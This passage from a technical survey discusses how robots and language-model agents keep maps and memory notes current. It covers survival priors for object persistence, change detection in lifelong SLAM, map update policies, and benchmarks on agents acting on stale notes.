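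This weakness led to a successor, which Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) present in *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*. Without observations, Perpetua's long forecasts settle into a repeating cycle that may not match the real one. The successor runs the persistence and emergence models side by side and weights each model $m$ by

$$P(m \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid m)^{\alpha}\; P_t(m), \qquad \alpha = e^{-\alpha_0 (t - t_N)}.$$

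$P_t(m)$ is a timetable for when the object is usually present, which can come from past data or from a language model's guess about household routines. As time passes after the last look at $t_N$, the exponent $\alpha$ shrinks and belief depends more on the timetable. In one experiment, the evidence had 1% of its original weight after five hours. Belief therefore fades towards what is normal for that hour of the week. For a mug that goes back to the cupboard every night, this makes much more sense than fading towards "gone".

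In a simulated test, the system trained on a month of ordinary weeks and was then tested on a long weekend, when Monday and Friday followed the weekend pattern. Its average error was 0.042 with a timetable learned from data and 0.044 with one from the language model. Perpetua had an average error of 0.066, and a purely rhythmic forecast had an error of 0.151 because it couldn't adapt.

In a real laboratory, a robot had to find objects up to a week after its last map update. It succeeded on 69 of 100 requests, compared with 41 for a robot that used the last map unchanged, which found none of the objects that had moved. But the researchers moved the objects by hand according to a schedule, which suits a method that learns schedules. On the car-park photographs, the successor did about as well as Perpetua.

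### Where the lifetimes come from

The simplest policy is one decay rate for every fact. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, gives stored facts a default half-life of 30 days, so confidence in a person's birthplace halves as fast as confidence in a hotel's room price. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) instead learns a different rate for each kind of knowledge, by applying survival analysis to how long stored values lasted before they were replaced.

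Knowing what kind of physical object something is isn't always enough to predict how long it will stay where it was seen. *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a car at a traffic light and one in a parking space. Its system uses a vision-language model to estimate from a single picture when a quarter of comparable objects would have left and when three quarters would have. The model estimated 0.4 and 20 seconds for a car in a driving lane, and 1 and 6 hours for a parked car. A method that needs less computation, because it looks up a lifetime by class, gave both cars 1 to 8 hours.

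HiPer, the mapping system from the first section, estimates an object's departure rate $\lambda$ without using classes or language models. Canh and colleagues store how long each training object stayed in place. For a new object, HiPer finds the 30 training objects most like it in appearance and size and estimates $\lambda$ from their records, giving the closest matches the most weight.

It then learns each object's own rate. Let $p$ be the probability that the object stays put for one more day. HiPer starts with

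$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\kappa m,\; \kappa(1-m)), \qquad m = e^{-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is per day and $\kappa = 32$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two parameters, so that the predicted chance of staying another day is $a/(a+b)$. Each day the object stays adds about 1 to $a$, and each departure adds about 1 to $b$. For a mug with a mean stay of two days, $a = 19.4$ and $b = 12.6$, which gives 61%. After ten daily hits the figure is 70%, and after a hundred it is 90%. The persistence filter with a constant hazard would give 61% every time. If HiPer recognises the mug on another table, it counts this as a departure from the old place and carries $a$ and $b$ over to the new one.

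Canh and colleagues tested HiPer on 120 simulated sequences of eight visits each. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a system gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. HiPer scored 0.265 and a persistence filter with a single tuned rate scored 0.341, which correspond to typical probabilities of 77% and 71% for the true outcome. HiPer scored better in 116 of the 120 sequences.

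Most of the gain came from the look-alikes. HiPer scored 0.326 when all objects shared one starting rate, and 0.274 when the researchers removed only the learning of individual rates. A hand-set table of lifetimes, such as one to three days for a mug and one to five years for a sofa, scored 0.545. With correct labels for every object, the table ranked objects well by how likely they were to leave, but its lifetimes didn't match those in the simulated homes. People may be better at judging which objects move more often than at judging how often each one moves.

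HiPer's better probabilities did not lead to better deletions. About 10% of the objects it deleted were still in place, compared with 9% for the single-rate filter, and both methods left almost no stale entries. The better probabilities should matter more for deciding where to search or what to check.

On scans of 47 real environments, HiPer again had the best score, 0.310 against 0.377 for the single-rate filter. Learning each object's own rate made no difference, but the test was unlikely to reveal one because 44% of the predictions came before the system had any history of the object, and only 23 objects left the scene. The scans also lacked reliable dates, so Canh and colleagues treated them as one day apart.

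### When to look again

A survival prior also gives a schedule for checking. Suppose the robot wants to look again when the probability that an object is still in place falls to $s$. With a constant hazard, the time to wait after a reliable sighting is

$$t = -(\text{mean stay}) \times \ln s.$$

For $s = 0.9$, the robot should check the mug, whose mean stay is two days, after five hours, and a sofa, whose mean stay is two years, after 77 days. Adkins and colleagues use a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, with $S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$ and a waiting time of $\tau(-\ln s)^{1/k}$. For the parked car, they estimate $k = 0.88$ and $\tau = 4.1$ hours, so the probability that it is still there falls to 90% after 19 minutes and to 50% after 2.7 hours. The right value of $s$ depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake does, which a later section covers.

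The robot in *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) gives each object a score for how likely it is to be where the robot last saw it. While the object is out of view, the score falls, faster for a chair than for a coffee table, and the robot goes back to areas with low scores. The score stops falling at the threshold for deletion, so the robot never deletes an object just because it hasn't looked. In three real environments, the robot detected 95% of changes on average. The settings have to suit the number of looks per visit, though. When Canh and colleagues ran a version of this scoring method with only one look per visit, a single miss was never enough to cross the threshold, so the method kept every object that was no longer there.

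An agent with many entries can't check them all on time. Search engines have this problem on a huge scale because they store copies of web pages that keep changing. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) recounts that there is a better policy than checking all pages equally often or checking each in proportion to how often it changes. The best policy may ignore the fastest-changing pages altogether. If a page changes a hundred times a day, a new copy stays correct for about 14 minutes on average, so it is better to check a different page. Likewise, a robot might do better to search for a pen when somebody needs it than to keep track of where it is.

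Sometimes an agent also receives hints that something has changed. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, study the notices that websites send to search engines. In one large set of pages, fewer than one notice in five went with a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. If $\alpha$ is the rate of changes without a notice and $q$ is the share of notices that are false, then after time $t$ and $n$ notices

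$$P(\text{copy still correct}) = e^{-\alpha t}\, q^{\,n}.$$

Each notice therefore has the same effect as waiting an extra $-\ln(q)/\alpha$. If unannounced changes come every ten days on average and 80% of notices are false, one notice adds 2.2 days to the copy's adjusted age. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the best policy is to check a page when this adjusted age reaches a threshold set for that page.

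### Lifetimes from the wrong world

All these schedules depend on accurate lifetimes. *Learning to Crawl* (2019) notes that imprecise estimates of change rates can lead to a persistently poor schedule. Suppose a robot learned in quiet homes that mugs stay in place for two weeks on average, and now works in an office where they stay for two days. It plans to check each mug after a day and a half, when it expects the probability of finding it to have fallen to 90%. By then, the true probability is $0.9^7$, or 48%, because mugs in the office stay a seventh as long as the robot assumes.

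Canh and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a third test, on 26 robot visits to five rooms where people rearranged objects between almost every pair of visits. HiPer's lifetimes came from simulated homes and could be weeks long. HiPer scored 1.528, far worse than the 0.69 a system would get by giving every object a 50% chance.

They then added a correction that multiplies all the departure rates by a common factor,

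$$\gamma = \frac{c + \text{observed departures}}{c + \text{expected departures}},$$

where $c$ sets how slowly the factor moves away from 1. With $c = 5$, five expected departures and twenty observed ones, $\gamma$ is 2.5, and a lifetime of two weeks becomes 5.6 days. This improved the score only to 1.277, perhaps because there were only about five visits to each room. When HiPer instead learned its lifetimes from the other four rooms, it scored 0.498, but the persistence filter with a single rate did better still, at 0.427. If people rearrange things at random, an object's appearance tells the robot little about how long it will stay.

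The survival prior is also a reference model, so it can be wrong or go stale. The agent's checks on objects also test the prior. A robot that looks at each object when the probability that it is still in place has fallen to 90% should find about one in ten gone. If the assumed lifetimes are right and the objects move independently, the chance of finding five or more of the first ten gone is 0.0016.

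## Finding what has changed in a robot's map

A robot that goes back to check a place has to work out where it is before it can tell what has moved. It usually does so by comparing its sensor readings with the same map it is trying to check. Roboticists call the combined task simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), or *lifelong* SLAM when the robot has to keep its map correct over repeated visits to a place that changes.

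### Position errors that look like changes

Suppose a robot is in a bare corridor where the end wall is the only landmark that shows how far along it is. Based on its map and wheel sensors, the robot expects the wall to be 10.0 m ahead, but its range sensor measures 9.0 m. Either the wall has moved a metre closer, or the robot has rolled a metre further than its wheel sensors recorded. A robot that trusts its map attributes the difference to wheel-sensor error and moves its estimated position forward by a metre. The expected and measured distances now match, so the robot has no sign left that anything changed.

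Other landmarks help, but only to a degree. Suppose the robot can also see three doorways, all exactly where the map shows them. If it chooses the position that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, it moves its estimate forward by 0.25 m. The end wall then seems to have moved by 0.75 m and each doorway by 0.25 m in the opposite direction, so one real change looks like four. If the robot instead chooses the position that fits the most landmarks, it gets the right answer, because the three doorways all fit the true position. But this method also fails if most of the landmarks have moved together, as when workers shift the shelves in a warehouse.

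Errors in heading are worse, because their effect grows with distance. If the robot's heading is off by one degree, a wall 20 m away seems to have moved 35 cm.

An extreme case arises when someone switches a robot off, carries it to another room and switches it on again. The robot starts a new map and joins it to the old one when it recognises a place. If two corridors look alike, it may join the maps in the wrong position, and walls from one map then cut across rooms in the other. Holoch, Kurz and Biber (2022), in *Detecting Invalid Map Merges in Lifelong SLAM*, distinguish this from real change by how much of the scene disagrees. Their program compares the points of recent scans with earlier scans and classifies each as agreeing, contradicting or uninformative. It then computes

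$$r = \frac{N_{\text{contradicting}}}{N_{\text{agreeing}} + N_{\text{contradicting}}},$$

and if $r$ exceeds a threshold, the robot separates the maps again. A moved sofa contradicts a few points, while a wrong join usually contradicts a great many.

This ratio separated wrong joins from correct ones with an AUC of 0.974 on 436 recorded sequences from flats and offices, and 0.987 on 1,114 sequences from a university building. The robot may still undo a correct join if people have thoroughly rearranged a room, or keep a wrong one if two rooms have the same shape.

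### From a scan to a list of changes

Once the robot has aligned its new scan with the map, it can trace the path of each sensor beam. Each reading from a laser range sensor, or lidar, shows that there is a surface where the beam ended and nothing solid along the way. It doesn't show what lies behind that surface. Comparing the beams with the old map has five possible results.

| Old map | New scan | Conclusion |
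|---|---|---|
| Empty | Surface | A new surface has appeared |
| Surface | Empty | The old surface has gone |
| Surface | Surface | No change |
| Unknown | Surface | Newly mapped, so no evidence of change |
| Surface | Hidden from view | Undecided |

If the wall has moved from 10.0 m to 9.0 m, the robot finds a new surface in space that used to be empty. It can't mark the old wall as gone, because the new one hides the place where it stood. If the wall has instead moved from 10.0 m to 11.0 m, the beams cross the old wall's position, so the robot marks that wall as gone. The surface at 11.0 m counts as newly mapped, since the old wall used to hide it. From this side, the robot records either an appearance or a disappearance but never both, and it can't tell from the rules that a single wall has moved.

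The last row of the table corresponds to "no evidence" in the persistence filter. *ARGOS* (Xu, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to camera images.

The comparison also needs some tolerance. Holoch and colleagues count a point as contradicting an earlier scan only if it lies more than 10 cm in front of the surfaces that the scan recorded in nearly the same direction. A single scan that agrees with a point outweighs all the scans that contradict it, because lidar beams sometimes pass straight through an obstacle. These rules make false alarms rarer, but presumably also cause some real changes to be missed.

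### An early design

*Dynamic Pose Graph SLAM* (Walcott-Bryant, Kaess and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the earlier systems that work this way. A *pose graph* stores the robot's positions along its route, the laser scan taken at each position, and the estimated displacements between positions. On a new pass, the program compares the new scan with old scans that cover the same area and looks for points without a match. It divides the new scan into bins by angle and counts the place as changed if enough bins contain unmatched points. It then labels points by rules like those in the table.

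To repair the map, the program divides every scan into a few sectors, like slices of a cake, and switches off any old sector containing a surface that is no longer there. When too few sectors of a scan remain, the program stops using that scan and tries to delete it. The repaired map, called the "active map", describes the present, while a separate "dynamic map" records what has appeared and disappeared.

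Walcott-Bryant and colleagues tested the system in a reading room at MIT, where they moved boxes between 20 passes. They also tested it on recordings of 60 passes over five weeks in a university building in Tübingen. Deleting outdated scans reduced the number of stored positions by almost half in both places. In the reading room, the average error of the mapped walls ranged from 3.4 to 13.3 cm, about the same as without deletion. But switching off a whole sector also discards good points. Walcott-Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that some outdated points stayed in the map and some points on unmoved objects vanished, but give no rates for either error. They also assumed that nothing changes during a pass and that other software has already removed people from the scans.

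### Current systems

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Map*, treat passing people and lasting changes as one problem. Their system divides space into 10 cm cubes. For each cube it stores the probability $p$ that something occupies it now, a long-term version $\pi$ of that probability, a stability score, and the time of the last update. Before it uses a new reading, it predicts

$$\hat{p} = w\,p + (1-w)\,\pi, \qquad w = \left(\frac{1}{1 + \Delta t/\tau}\right)^2,$$

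where $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update and $\tau$ is larger for stable cubes. If the robot saw the cube a moment ago, $w$ is close to 1 and the prediction follows the cube's latest state. By the time $\Delta t$ equals $\tau$, the latest state counts for only a quarter. Each update moves $\pi$ at most 2% of the way towards $p$, so $\pi$ needs about 35 updates to get halfway. A pedestrian therefore leaves hardly any trace in it, while a parked car gradually does.

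Kim and colleagues compared the system with two earlier ones, LT-mapper and ELite, on two visits to a car park. They scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changes that are real) with recall (the share of real changes that a system reports).

| System | F1, appeared | F1, disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| LT-mapper | 0.164 | 0.680 |
| ELite | 0.267 | 0.555 |
| MTD-Map | 0.643 | 0.755 |

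MTD-Map took 403 seconds, about a quarter of LT-mapper's time and 8% of ELite's. Its advantage on new structures depends on grouping the cubes that belong to one object, which raised its precision there from 0.107 to 0.618. Even with grouping, more than a third of the points it reported as new were not new. All three systems received scans that were already aligned, so the test left out the position errors that make the problem hard.

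A working robot keeps realigning its old scans, because each visit gives it better information about its earlier routes. Evidence that it computed before a realignment is then in the wrong place. *SEAM* (Kim, 2026) cuts each route into short stretches and stores the evidence relative to a reference point for each stretch, so the evidence moves when the robot corrects its estimate of the route.

Kim tested this on repeated drives of more than 6 km each. With one reference point per drive, the remaining mismatch was 0.89 m after two drives and 1.78 m after five. With one per stretch, it was 12 mm after two drives and 21 mm after five. A mismatch of 1.78 m would be enough to make an unchanged wall look as if it had been replaced by another one beside it.

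SEAM also accounts for beams that skim along a wall, which can seem to pass through it and be counted as evidence that the wall has gone. It gives more weight to evidence from beams that arrived from varied directions. On a construction site, SEAM removed workers and vehicles from the map with F1 scores of 96.9% to 97.8%, compared with 90.5% to 94.1% for ELite. It took 95 seconds, compared with 1,770 for ELite. For changes *between* visits, which make a map stale, Kim shows convincing pictures but gives no error rates.

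Xu and colleagues' system, Argos, works from ordinary camera images and doesn't need to know where the camera was. They added layers to a neural network that other researchers had trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D, and trained only the new layers to compare two visits and mark the changed pixels. The score is the number of pixels marked as changed in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number marked in either. On an existing set of real videos, Argos scored 62.5% and the best earlier method scored 30.3%. On 19 harder pairs of videos that Xu and colleagues recorded, two versions of Argos scored 47.7% and 50.9%, compared with 32.9% for the best earlier method.

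Each comparison of up to 64 images takes 0.59 seconds, fast enough to use while a robot is exploring. In simulated rooms, the full mapping system left 38% fewer "ghost" points (remnants of things from the wrong visit) than simply merging the two visits did. But Argos failed on a scene recorded at noon and again at night, because it couldn't align the two visits. It also misses small, distant objects, and it can't match a chair missing from one room to the same chair in another. Systems that track whole objects aim to make such matches. *OASIS-Map* (2026) describes one that gathers evidence over repeated views before matching objects between visits, since a robot often sees only part of an object.

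### How often driving maps go stale

In most of these tests, researchers chose places they knew had changed. A working robot will mostly visit places that haven't changed, and the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how rare real changes are.

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) measured how often maps for self-driving cars go out of date. These maps record individual lane markings and pedestrian crossings. They collected 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds each, from a fleet in six North American cities. More than 200 contain a real change that had made the car's map stale. They also divided the cities into tiles of 30 by 30 m and counted permanent changes to lanes and crossings over five months. In Pittsburgh, 7 of every 1,000 regularly visited tiles changed, and in Palo Alto fewer than 1. A car met a changed tile once in every 18,124 tile entries. Although that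 is rare for one car, drivers would meet changed tiles up to 9.5 billion times a year if all American roads changed as often as these city streets.

Because real changes were scarce, Lambert and Hays kept them for testing and trained their detectors on synthetic ones. They took recordings with correct maps and altered the maps in six ways, such as deleting a crossing, adding a bicycle lane or changing the colour of a line. The detectors then had to judge whether the map matched the camera image.

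Lambert and Hays's best detector was right about 84% of the time on synthetic changes but only 73% on real ones, where it recognised 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones. Guessing would give 50%. A control experiment helps to explain the drop. A detector given only the map, with no view of the road, still scored 84% on synthetic changes but only 54% on real ones. It had evidently learned to recognise signs of tampering in the map, such as odd asymmetries. They also gave every detector the car's accurate position, so their figures leave out the effect of position errors. They concluded that such a detector was still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

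### What a single alarm is worth

Even a far better detector would have trouble with changes this rare. Suppose it raises an alarm on 99% of changed tiles and on 1% of unchanged ones. With $p = 0.000055$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{changed} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)} \approx 0.005.$$

Only about 0.5% of the alarms are correct. In 18,124 tiles, or about 540 km of driving, the car passes one changed tile and gets about 181 false alarms.

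Repetition improves this quickly if the errors are independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the tile has changed by $0.99/0.01 = 99$.

| Agreeing alarms | Probability that the tile has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 98% |

At the accuracy Lambert and Hays measured, an alarm multiplies the odds of a change by only $0.72/0.26 = 2.8$, so after one alarm the probability of a change is still about one in 6,500. A look without an alarm lowers the odds. On average, it would take about 21 independent looks at a changed tile to make a change more likely than not.

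Twenty-one frames from the same drive wouldn't be enough, because they share the same glare, wet road or parked lorry. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) notes that detection from a single drive produces false changes because one vehicle's view is biased, and distinguishes it from detection that combines several drives. Three alarms from different cars on different days come much closer to the 98% in the table, although cars with the same software may still make the same mistakes. A later section covers how to find independent sources.

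The base rate also depends on how long ago anyone last checked the tile. If no car has entered a Pittsburgh tile for five months, the probability that it has changed is about 0.7%, and one alarm from the 99% detector raises it to 40%. In Palo Alto, the same alarm after the same gap raises the probability to 6.5%. A persistence model can supply the base rate for each place. Where change is likely, the robot then needs fewer alarms to conclude that the map is out of date.

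Since 2021, researchers have worked on several of these weaknesses. *M3TR* (2024) observes that real changes follow local patterns and leave most of the scene as it was, while many synthetic changes don't fit the sensor data. It proposes training on more realistic outdated maps. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the car's exact position is known. Its system sorts map elements into matched, outdated and new while it locates the car, and it can leave outdated elements out of the position estimate so that a repainted line doesn't shift the estimate sideways. A cloud service then merges observations from many cars. *SceneEdited* (2025) supplies pairs of outdated and current three-dimensional city maps for testing how well a system updates a map as well as how well it detects changes. The gap between synthetic and real changes has narrowed but not closed. A version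 of Argos that Xu and colleagues trained only on synthetic changes scored 39.8% on the existing real videos, while the version also trained on real changes scored the 62.5% given above.

### Keep the old map, replace it or adapt it

A robot that has found a difference still has to decide what to do with its map. Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, compared several policies on a robot that drove the same short loop through a park in Czechia 178 times over three months, by day and by night, in sunshine and light rain. (The comparison is older than the current systems described above.)

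An operator first drove the robot around the loop. The robot stored 32 local maps along the way, each consisting of an image and its distinctive visual features, such as the corner of a roof. On later runs, it matched these features to its current view and measured how far each had shifted sideways. It took the most common shift as its steering error, so this robot finds its position by voting. Four of the policies show the main choices:

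- The static policy never changed the original map.
- The latest-map policy replaced the whole map after every run.
- The score-based policy raised a feature's score when it matched correctly and lowered it when it matched wrongly. After each run, it replaced the 5% of features with the lowest scores.
- The predictive policy also looked for cycles in when each feature was visible, such as day and night, and used the features that it expected to see at that hour.

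The predictive policy located the robot most accurately, followed by the score-based one. The static map gave stable results until the light changed a lot, and then navigation failed. With the score-based map, the robot could start in the late afternoon and keep going into the night.

The latest map did badly, even though it was always the most up to date. The robot's estimate of its heading is never exact, so it stores each new map slightly out of place, and the next run starts with that error and adds another. Halodová and colleagues quote a name for this, a "photocopy of a photocopy". If each run adds a random error of 1 cm, the typical error after 178 runs is $\sqrt{178} \approx 13$ cm. The drift in the park became prominent only after many runs, so a short trial could have made this policy look fine.

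A single bad run can do much more damage. Suppose a passing van blocks most of the camera's view, and the robot settles on a shift that is half a metre wrong. Under the latest-map policy, it stores every new feature half a metre out of place and discards the old ones. On the next run, all the features vote for the same wrong shift, and nothing in the map can reveal the error. Under the score-based policy, the same mistake affects 25 of the 500 features in a local map. The other 475 outvote them on the next run, and the misplaced features lose points for matching wrongly. Filling half the map with misplaced features would take at least ten bad runs in a row, all with the same error.

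Both adaptive policies worked best when a feature lost no points for going unmatched. This makes sense for changes that recur. A tree trunk that is invisible at night is still there, and a robot that lowered its score every night might delete it before it was next useful.

Gradual adaptation is slow when the surroundings change suddenly, such as when someone fells the trees along the path. At 25 features per run, the robot needs 20 runs to renew a local map completely. Replacing 5% at a time can also hide a slow change, as with the partition that moved gradually across the room. Both problems are easier to manage if the robot keeps its old map when it makes a new one. Holoch and colleagues' robot saves a backup before it joins two maps, so it can restore the old one if the join proves wrong. Another policy used in the park stored an additional local map whenever too few features matched,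 and used whichever map best fitted the current view. However, keeping a full history takes a lot of memory and computation. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) gives this as one of the main reasons lifelong SLAM remains unsolved.

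## Language-model agents that act on outdated notes

A robot's map describes a place, but the notes of a language-model agent can describe almost anything, such as a user's diet or the layout of a website. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent saves notes outside the model and looks up a few of them for each task. A search program usually turns every note into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the request, then fetches the notes with the highest cosine similarity,

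$$\text{sim}(q, n) = \frac{q \cdot n}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert n \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the vector of the request and $n$ that of the note. Nothing in this formula depends on when the agent wrote the note or on whether it is still true.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. If the user then asks for a commute plan, a search of the assistant's notes is likely to fetch the outdated cycling note, because it resembles the request, and miss the note about the injury, because it doesn't.

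Widely used products have this problem too. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives staleness as one reason the company rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. From 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during chats, and OpenAI acknowledges that these notes tended to become inaccurate over time. In 2025 it added a process that reorganises the notes in the background.

### Two versions of one fact

Similarity also fails when the old and new notes match the request equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The store held every version of each fact, and 468 questions asked for the current one. A similarity search ranked an obsolete version first 53% of the time, which is no better than chance with about two versions per fact.

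Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the obsolete version was still among the results the language model had to read. When Murshed gave the top five notes to Qwen2.5-14B without showing their dates, sorting lowered the share of correct answers from 56% to 33%. With GLM-4.6, the share rose from 61% to 68%.

Murshed traced the harm to the leftover versions by comparing two stores that returned the same top note for every question. One kept the obsolete versions and the other overwrote them. Qwen2.5-14B answered 33% of questions correctly from the first store and 98% from the second. When each note included its year, the model scored 98% with both. Showing dates takes almost no effort, so every agent should probably do it, although it works only if the dates are right.

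Telling a model which note is newer isn't always enough, though. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements in a memory and told the model that higher numbers replace lower ones. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the current statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact.

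| Model | Correct with three unrelated statements | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Every new error was the obsolete answer. In a related test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% correctly when given about four retrieved statements but only 32% when given about 34, although the current statement was always among them. So retrieving more notes as a precaution can reduce accuracy.

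Old notes may not explain the whole drop after the swap. In one question, the memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later lists Thomas Kyd. The "current" answer is invented, and the "obsolete" one is what a model would have learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that many of their questions are like this, so a model may have answered from its training rather than from the old note. Murshed used real facts, which may be why dates helped so much more there. Both models in the swap test are also small and come from the same developer.

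### When nobody mentions the old fact

In both of those tests, the new statement openly contradicts the old one, but people often don't talk that way. In STALE, a set of 400 scenarios, the user never says that the old fact no longer holds, so the assistant has to infer it. Half of the scenarios contain a *direct* conflict, in which both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The other half contain a *propagated* conflict, in which a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as when the broken leg rules out cycling.

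Language models wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues buried each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in all. They then asked three kinds of question, which for the cyclist would be:

- A direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
- A question that assumes the old fact: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
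- A task that depends on the new fact: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for direct conflicts and then for propagated ones. LightMem, which stores and retrieves notes, ran on GPT-4o-mini. The other results come from models that read the history directly, though Chao and colleagues shortened it for GPT-4o-mini, keeping both key conversations.

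| System | Direct question | Old fact assumed | Task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |

Gemini-3.1-pro did best of the nine plain models and five existing memory systems. On direct conflicts, it recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it, but only 30% of the time when the question assumed the outdated fact was still true. In those cases it evidently had the information but still accepted the assumption. Real users often ask such questions, because they forget what they have told an assistant or because somebody else may be asking on their behalf.

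These scores measure performance on difficult cases, not how often assistants fail in ordinary use. To write the propagated conflicts, a language model was told to act as a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the assistant should conclude that the user has moved. A cautious person might wonder whether the user was on holiday, but such ambiguity can't explain the drop from 92% to 30%, because both figures come from the same scenarios. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 240.

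### Noticing is not acting

STALE also shows a gap between recognising that a fact is outdated and using the new one. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of direct conflicts but used the new fact in only 39% of the tasks. The two abilities seem partly separate, since a few systems with low scores did better on the tasks than on the direct questions.

Chao and colleagues examined the notes that LightMem retrieved. For questions that assumed the old fact, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved notes 77.5% of the time, but LightMem still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. For the tasks, it failed 79% of the time when it had retrieved the new evidence. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly said that the user had moved when asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but it began listing Seattle neighbourhood resources when asked for them. For the request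 for resources, the old Seattle note ranked first among the retrieved notes and the best Austin note ranked tenth.

Agents that use tools show the same gap. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the latest value of a fact was among the retrieved notes in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) objects that STALE tests whether an agent knows that a value is stale, not whether it avoids making a tool call based on it. STALE's task questions come closer to testing this, but the agent answers them with advice, such as a commute plan, rather than a tool call.

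In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested agents that had to cross an 8 × 8 grid of ice, where stepping into a hole ended the game. Each agent had a note for every square recording whether it was safe. In the main test, the researchers then changed a cluster of squares, which made about 14% of the notes wrong. The agents could see the complete current grid at every step, so they didn't need the notes. The table gives the share of games that ended in a hole, based on 250 games for each figure.

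| Model | No notes | All notes | Filtered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with stale notes as with no notes, even though the current description of the grid clearly showed the hole. It died after 8.5 steps on average, while its successful games took 14.5. The stale notes harmed all four models, but the newer ones less.

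The filter asks the same model to compare the notes with the current grid, ten at a time, and removes those that conflict with the grid. Small batches matter for GPT-4o, which still died in 66% of games when it checked all 64 notes at once. The filter removed most of the harm for GPT-4o and Claude. It almost never made an agent safer than having no notes, but it had little chance to in this test, because the agent could already see everything the notes described. A robot that sees only one room at a time would lose much more by discarding its map.

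A better filter would have made little difference to GPT-4o. When Sun and Zhang used the true state of the grid to remove every wrong note and no others, its success rate changed by no more than two percentage points. They also found games in which the filter had worked well and GPT-4o still stepped into a hole that a removed note had marked as safe. Sun and Zhang take this as evidence that the remaining problem is how GPT-4o chooses actions. They are probably right, but the problem may have little to do with memory, since GPT-4o fell into holes in 28% of games when it had no notes to mislead it.

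Models can fail to identify stale notes when the evidence is an image. All four models in the table could identify them from a text description of the grid, with average F1 scores above 0.88. When Sun and Zhang showed them the same grids as pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.13, GPT-4o's fell by 0.60, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 rejected 4.5% of the "safe" notes for squares that had become holes and 5.0% of those for squares that were still safe, so the picture made practically no difference to its judgments. It still wrote fluent reasons for them, often describing squares that weren't in the image. In a smaller test of navigation from pictures, filtering the notes gave no consistent benefit.

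### Notes that lose the update

Some agents avoid accumulating notes by keeping one short summary and rewriting it as they go, but a new fact may never make it into the summary. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured this problem with 78 questions about facts that changed during real conversations. The agent read the conversations one at a time, rewrote a summary of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the summary alone. GPT-5.4 answered 77% of the questions correctly from its summary, compared with 92% when it could read the full conversations. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 63% and 82%. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

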